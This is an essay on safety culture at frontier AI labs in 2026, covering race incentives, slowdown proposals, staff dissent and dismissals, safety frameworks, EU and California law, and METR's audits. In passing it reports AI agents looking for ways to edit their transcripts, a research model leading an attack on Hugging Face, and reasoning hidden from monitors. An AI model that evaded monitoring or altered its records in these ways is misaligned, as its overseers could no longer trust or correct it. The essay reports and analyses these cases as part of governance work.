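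Promotion has a similar effect. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, the company has historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and a team built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks. The engineer admired this, and he thought everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. But he also observed that problems researchers consider boring or solved probably won't get worked on. Much safety work is boring in this way. For example, repeatedly checking that scoring code cannot read a model's reasoning doesn't lead to a product launch. His account covers only about a year at one company, but any employer that rewards speed and originality will probably see less maintenance.

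Lab staff are also self-selected. Someone who thinks it wrong to build frontier AI is unlikely to apply, and someone who comes to think so will probably leave. The people who remain have mostly found a way to live with the risk, so the case for staying at the front looks more widely accepted inside a lab than it would be among equally well-informed people elsewhere. No study has measured the strength of this effect, but it would help explain how Marks's more senior colleagues can be more worried and still work there.

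### A delay that neither lab would choose alone

Even if staff had no shares or ambitions, a delay would still help rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to delay its next model or race. The market is worth 10 points. The labs split it equally if they make the same choice, but if only one races, that lab takes the whole market. Racing is also dangerous, and each lab that races causes 4 points of expected damage to itself and 4 to the other lab. The table gives Lab A's result first and Lab B's second.

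| | Lab B delays | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| **Lab A races** | 6, −4 | −3, −3 |

Both labs prefer a joint delay, in which each gains 5, to a joint race, in which each loses 3. But if Lab B delays, Lab A gains 6 by racing and only 5 by delaying, and if Lab B races, Lab A loses 3 by racing and 4 by delaying. Both labs race because racing improves a lab's own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, though it lowers the other lab's payoff by 9.

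Delaying would become the better choice, whatever the rival did, if a government fined each racing lab 2 points. It would also become the better choice if each lab believed that its own racing did more harm. If the damage rises from 4 to 6, a lab that races alone gets 4, less than the 5 it would get from a joint delay. When its rival races, it loses 6 by delaying and 7 by racing. Persuading a lab's leaders can therefore matter even without an agreement, but only if they attribute the danger to their own work. Leaders who think the danger comes mainly from less careful rivals will keep racing even if they sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone.

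A joint delay is also easier to sustain if the labs face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. If one lab races secretly, the other finds out after *n* rounds, and both race from then on. Keeping to the delay is then at least as good as cheating if 9δ^*n* ≥ 1. With δ at one half, the agreement holds if a lab would discover cheating within three rounds and fails if discovery takes four. Faster detection is a reason to put inspectors inside labs even if they cannot stop anything. But inspection achieves little if a lab expects the first company with self-improving AI to win for good, because the lab would then have no later rounds of cooperation to lose.

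The model leaves a lot out. Labs sometimes delay alone, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did in August, probably because they lose much less business by waiting a few weeks than by losing the whole market. There are also more than two labs, and a lab outside an agreement can take customers from those that wait.

### Amodei's proposal and the law against agreements

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would, with their governments' help, agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles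 Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most achievable, and a speed limit on self-improving AI was the hardest.

This was a considerable change from his January essay. He still expected China to be difficult, but he now argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". In terms of the game, he thought the penalty for a modest delay would be smaller than people assumed.

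Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that progress should slow. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. President Trump said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, later called Amodei's plan an attempt to get rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. His suspicion is reasonable, since established labs do benefit from costly rules, but that doesn't make the rules unnecessary.

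Amodei also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. An agreement to release less capable models, or to release models later, could look like a violation. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including this exchange. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

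The suit may fail, because executives can publicly agree that a slowdown is desirable without agreeing to carry one out. It still gives every company lawyer a reason to advise silence. Meanwhile, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work, but their encouragement doesn't protect a company in a federal antitrust case.

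*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposed a narrower agreement. If a lab's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that lab would pause, and the other labs would pause similar work until they had suitable precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% said labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a trigger is easier to defend as a safety measure than a general promise to go slower, although rivals would still be agreeing to hold back products.

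The labs signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then, Amodei had published a second essay proposing, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The labs had made it easier to notice when a company races, but racing was no less profitable.

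### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse, which he called "exit", and complaining to those in charge, which he called "voice". Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, but if those who care most leave first, there may be nobody left to complain. AI lab staff have tried both, with mixed results.

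In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Within days of the Vox report, Altman apologised and OpenAI began to release former staff from the terms. Dissent almost certainly caused this change. Former employees had revealed a specific practice that the company could not defend and could drop at little expense.

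**The "right to warn" letter.** The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to allow criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks and promise not to retaliate. They wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The letter made whistleblower protection a political issue, and legislators later took it up. Its effect inside the labs is hard to find, and two years later safety staff were again saying that OpenAI had punished them for talking.

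*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week in February 2026. The resignations drew attention, but no policy change can be traced to them. In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model outgrew its safeguards.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. A copy of the list made on 28 July (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to Congressman Gottheimer's statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher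 at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff.

This dissent was unusually safe. The signatories made no demand of their employers, Pachocki was among them, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Even so, 267 of the people on the July list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at another company, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge. That is probably its main achievement, because an engineer who privately favours a slowdown behaves differently once she knows that more than a thousand others favour one too, and that they also know this.

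OpenAI paused some training in August, and Nolan reports that the letter was part of the reason. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and its next model's hacking abilities as its reasons, and either would have been enough. The letter more plausibly made it easier for Amodei and Altman to endorse a slowdown in September, since so many of their staff had already endorsed one.

**Coxon's resignation.** By 13 September, Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation in 2024, according to paddo. Staff at several labs urged their executives to pause. Amodei's essay followed within days, so the resignation probably influenced its timing. The essay's content is less likely to have come from the resignation, because Altman said slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause.

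Coxon was also reacting to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told the Wall Street Journal that it had shocked him, and he quit days after it came out. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI would soon dismiss, had been the company's main technical contact for the investigators. Without people still inside OpenAI who were willing to help outsiders, Coxon would have had less to react to.

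Two days after Coxon's posts, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage, according to The Irish Times. No lab is known to have changed anything because of the group so far.

The idea has a partial precedent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, and many threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days. The most effective collective action by AI lab staff to date restored a chief executive whom the board had accused of not being candid. A similar threat over safety would need support from far more than the 8–10% in Wang's estimate, or from a smaller group whom the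 lab could not replace.

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The inquiry began after a news site reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Security staff suspected a leak to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages with him, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

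OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that its investigation had found more than the researchers disclosed, but it did not say what. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details, only a verbal explanation that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

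The design of a lab's models is one of its legitimate secrets. Anthropic also excludes model designs, in writing, from what its staff may share with METR. The three asked OpenAI to set out similar rules, keep its models' reasoning readable, and honour its promise of outside auditors.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all this, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations. The dismissals did not cause the agreements, since Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access in September, but the publicity may have made that promise harder to abandon. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less access than Altman promised. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish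 it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. If an employee tells the evaluators something important, whether the public hears it still depends partly on OpenAI's permission.

The dismissals are more likely to silence colleagues, as the three researchers had warned. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz argues that expressing support for open discussion is easy for OpenAI, so it will have to show more credibly that safety advocacy doesn't harm a career.

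### Whether resignations spread a safety culture or drain it

When people leave a lab, it immediately loses their expertise. A December 2023 announcement of OpenAI's Superalignment grants credited ten researchers and other specialists. Transformer found that only three of them were still at the company the following May. Newcomers then learned what was normal from those who remained.

Some of the concerned staff who leave one lab join another. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* observes that many who left OpenAI in 2024 kept working on AI. But this moves concerned people to the place that needs them least. If five of a lab's ten concerned employees move to a lab that already has a hundred, the first group shrinks by half and the second grows by 5%. If Shlegeris is right that the first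 few make the most difference, the industry as a whole is worse off, even though everyone who moved is happier and perhaps more productive.

Resignations can still help labs that the person never worked for. People who leave can tell legislators and the public things that employees can't, and some, like Mishkin, organise those who stayed. Coxon's departure had more effect than most because Hubinger and Marks, who still had jobs to lose, confirmed much of what he said, and because their chief executive responded to the substance of it. The resignation will have made dissent easier inside Anthropic if staff there conclude that they can speak as bluntly as Hubinger did and keep their jobs. Three weeks later, OpenAI's staff had reason to conclude that they couldn't do so at their own company.

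Whether a researcher should leave depends on what she can still do inside the lab. If she can block a release, repair the monitoring or help an outside investigation, she probably does more good by staying, especially if few colleagues would do the same. If managers always refuse her requests, she gives up much less by leaving, and may be more useful outside if she can explain publicly what they refused. Moving to a more careful competitor is not an obvious solution. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he found that his colleagues understood the danger better but were still racing to build AI.

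## Written commitments, outside rules and the measurement of culture

Researchers leave and executives change their minds, so people who want a lab's good habits to last have tried putting them in writing. A lab can publish a commitment, and a government can turn it into a legal duty. Either is of little use unless someone can check whether the lab is complying.

### How a frontier safety framework works

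A frontier safety framework is essentially a set of if-then promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, and the number more than doubled that year.

The lab first sets a threshold, which describes a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Staff test whether a model has the ability described, and if it does, the lab must have safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous answers and security that makes the model harder to steal. Someone senior then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

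In principle, the lab should also state how much risk it will tolerate, so that outsiders can check whether the safeguards match the threshold. Suppose it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and staff estimate the chance without safeguards at 1 in 500. The safeguards then have to cut that risk by at least 95%. Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely, but a lab that states no limit can decide what is acceptable after it has the test results.

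Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision about a model, but they must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, including to the thresholds that constrain them. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish a record of it.

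### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the framework with a version without this promise.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the other main changes. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against biological weapons. But it moved a stricter security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use, and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

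Anthropic (2026) explained that three things had not gone as it had hoped. First, the tests were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible". It also argued in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

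Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

They were still worried about the change. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention, while one that admits to a high risk in a long report and carries on will probably attract less of both. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might weaken their commitments too, without publishing the new reports. If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals on its roadmap, which would have required little of it.

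Some people felt misled, too. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones, but many readers took the pause as a firm promise, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Williams and Freund eventually took a mildly favourable view, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

That is a fair defence of the revision, but it also exposes a weakness in written promises. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because keeping it looked likely to require large sacrifices. A durable culture has to hold when it requires sacrifices, and Anthropic dropped this part of the policy before it could be tested.

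The policy did change behaviour when complying was moderately difficult. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply, and it switched on the stricter protections in May 2025. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, or if its competitors have all shown strong safety measures and its own fall short. It admits, though, that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either condition applies.

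The policy's sections on staff have become more useful than its sections on pausing. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one of the people they can report to is an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. At least 200 employees must see each Risk Report without redactions, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company had grown and some of the material was very sensitive.

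### What scores can reveal

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies, predates Anthropic's revision. Researchers, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, judged each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions.

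Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. This is somewhat encouraging, because companies can improve their governance, for example by appointing a risk officer, without a scientific breakthrough.

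Most of the companies had written down very little that would keep safety practices in place after particular people leave. Besides the poor marks for risk culture, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, although a durable culture has to catch problems that nobody was assigned to find. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a commitment.

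SaferAI's researchers accept that a young industry will score poorly against industries with decades of practice, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. A lab may not think to mention in a document about bioweapons that its engineers readily stop a doubtful test, while a lab whose staff are frightened could quickly improve its score by adding a paragraph on speaking up. Anthropic stated in writing that it did not train its models' reasoning to look a particular way, but its scoring code did so.

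The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index, including company policies on whistleblowing and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. In July 2025, the institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after reporters exposed its restrictive exit agreements. A published policy is worth having, but employees will judge it by how the company treats the first person who uses it.

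### What the law requires

A company can withdraw a voluntary safety framework whenever it likes. The European Union and California now require large developers to have a safety framework, so these developers can change what theirs says but can't simply drop it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
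| Since when | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Models used only inside the lab | Uncertain | Included |

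For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the European maximum would be $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Signing also gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for the people who assess the models. Anonymous surveys should find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and staff should be using the reporting channels. Signatories should also remind staff of the whistleblower policy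 every year and not retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities.

This is close to what INSAG asked of nuclear plants in 1991, and is probably the nearest lawmakers have come to regulating a lab's culture. But the drafters wrote the items as examples of good signs, and a regulator would struggle to prove in court that a company's leaders had set the wrong tone.

California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses SaferAI's complaint that companies had weakened commitments without explaining why. SaferAI's researchers note that the law is still unclear about what counts as a developer violating its own framework. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary.

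The framework that California requires must cover a company's own use of its models, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. The European duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Even in California, the reporting rules might not have covered that attack. Most of the state's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One category requires none of these. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did look for ways to edit their transcripts, but the company's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition.

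California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, and it leaves out contractors. It forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their report. An infrastructure engineer who notices a gap in the logs may have to rely on the state's older, general law. That law protects people who report suspected breaches of the law, so it may not cover someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

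The list of people an employee may report to is also short. It includes the state's attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would therefore get little help from it for their conversations with outside investigators.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees, but few frontier lab staff are likely to benefit because most work in California or London.

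### Measuring a culture

A regulator would need a way to measure culture to enforce the European promise. The usual starting point is a staff survey, but labs' experience with surveys so far is not reassuring. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence of how far its models could automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse and its framing was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. That survey was about productivity, but questions about whether staff feel safe speaking up have the same weaknesses, and staff have more reason not to answer them candidly.

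Counting reports of errors and near misses avoids asking people how they feel, but a rising count is ambiguous. Suppose a lab has 200 near misses in a year and staff report 20% of them, or 40. The next year it has 100, and staff, who now trust the system, report 60%. Reports have risen to 60 even though near misses have halved. A manager with a target for fewer reports would conclude that things had got worse, and could most easily meet the target by making people afraid to report. The share of reports that people sign may be more informative, because people who trust the system have less reason to stay anonymous.

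A record of overruled advice would be harder to make look better than it is. Each time executives rejected a safety recommendation, they would write down what it was, who rejected it and why, and someone would later add what happened. Anthropic does part of this, since its board and the trust receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report along with the executives' decision. An empty record could mean that executives accept every recommendation, or that advisers have learned which ones not to make.

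The sociologist Ron Westrum offered a way to put such evidence together. He sorted organisations by how they treat information, especially bad news. In a pathological organisation, leaders care mainly about power, so people hide problems and managers punish whoever mentions them. In a bureaucratic one, people follow the rules and guard their own departments, and a warning that fits no department's duties gets lost. In a generative one, people care mainly about the mission. They look for bad news, train colleagues to report it, and ask what caused each failure.

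Later researchers, including the psychologists Dianne Parker and Patrick Hudson, worked with oil companies and extended Westrum's scale to five steps. They added a reactive stage after the pathological one. A reactive organisation takes safety seriously after each accident. Their calculative stage resembles Westrum's bureaucratic type, with many procedures and statistics. A proactive organisation tries to anticipate problems, and a generative one treats safety as an ordinary part of how everyone works.

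The scale is helpful because an assessor can apply it to individual events. OpenAI's failure to pass on what some staff knew about the agents' message board looks bureaucratic rather than pathological, since nobody is known to have suppressed the information. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring say they were told that the tests had to stay on schedule, which would be worse. A single grade for the whole company would hide this difference. Nobody has shown that a lab's place on the scale predicts its accidents.

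*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, would have independent auditors collect this kind of evidence, with access to governance records, staff interviews and the models. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture in periodic deep reviews, make extra checks after a serious incident or a major release, and mark their conclusions as out of date once the underlying assumptions no longer hold. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. Brundage and his co-authors want the leading labs to reach the second level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody knows how to do that yet.

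### METR inside Anthropic

METR's inspection of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was the most thorough of any frontier lab so far. It examined speed rather than culture, but it also tested whether Anthropic's public account of itself was accurate. Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, although labs give it free access to their models.

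METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. It warned that it might be overstating the change, because the tasks are easy to check and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

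The factor of two matters because one threshold in Anthropic's policy is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines this as observing or expecting double the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so in Anthropic's example, effective computing power that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold (9^2).

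In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than double. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements.

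METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

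On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models.

The public statement in August was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the doubt, which made the company look further from its threshold than its own staff believed it might be. Anthropic also had something to gain from staying below the threshold. Under the July policy, once a model crosses it, the company must commission an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July, five weeks before the report came out. Its stated reason for the July change was sensible: to avoid counting cases where help from AI merely offset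 a slowdown elsewhere and progress stayed steady. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to stay under the threshold, but because it writes the definition itself, it can't easily prove that it didn't.

In Anthropic's favour, it invited METR in before its policy required it to, and handed over the private report that made the comparison possible. Anthropic also admitted in the August report that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Having to write such a report every few months at least gives staff an occasion to discover and admit such lapses.

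The public has to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a shortened version of a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is dangerous. But the officer responsible for the safety policy was also defending the company's trade secrets, and readers can't tell how much each concern influenced him. Brundage and his co-authors suggest giving the full text to boards and, in some cases, regulators, which would protect the secrets without letting the company decide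 what to hide.

The terms also vary between inspections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether for this October review of another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in an earlier pilot on the dangers of agents that labs use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Almost all of this access depends on the companies' goodwill. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power since April to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August one.

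### Protection or ritual

Outside inspection can make it easier for people inside a lab to be careful. A researcher who wants to delay a launch normally loses some standing with her colleagues. If an auditor will ask next month how the lab handled her finding, the launch manager has to explain himself too, and she no longer looks like the only obstacle. Inspecting every lab also makes caution less of a commercial disadvantage, because a lab that waits for its monitoring to work knows that its competitors must do the same. A voluntary system cannot guarantee this, because the least careful company can decline to take part.

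In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits can go wrong. Auditors can seldom check the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for checking it. The organisation responds by producing whatever records are easiest to audit. Power thought that a special department might then satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, or that people might organise their work around the audit and neglect whatever they couldn't document. Either way, the public is reassured, though the facts may not justify it.

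A lab that has signed the European code could put every employee through an annual course on raising concerns, file the certificate, and find in a survey that 94% feel comfortable raising them. An engineer who finds something worrying in a log file might still be told that the tests have to finish by Friday. Brundage and his co-authors worry about this problem, which they call a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to choose their own methods instead of confirming the measures a company prefers, and they want a separate body to audit the auditors.

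So far, METR's reviews of Anthropic seem to be more than rituals. METR's questions in 2025 led the company to discover that it had put pressure on a model's reasoning. In its May 2026 review, METR rejected an argument in a Risk Report, and in its November review it corrected the public record. But METR cannot make a lab slow down. In the nuclear industry, even inspections by rivals didn't fix the Peach Bottom plant until a regulator had shut it down.

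An auditor who suspects that a lab's safety process is a ritual could choose 20 warnings at random from the past year, including some that staff sent by chat or email, and trace each one to the person who decided what to do about it. That would take a few weeks and require access to people's messages, which a lab might resist. It would be much harder to prepare for than a questionnaire, because the lab would have had to handle the warnings properly before it knew which ones the auditor would pick.
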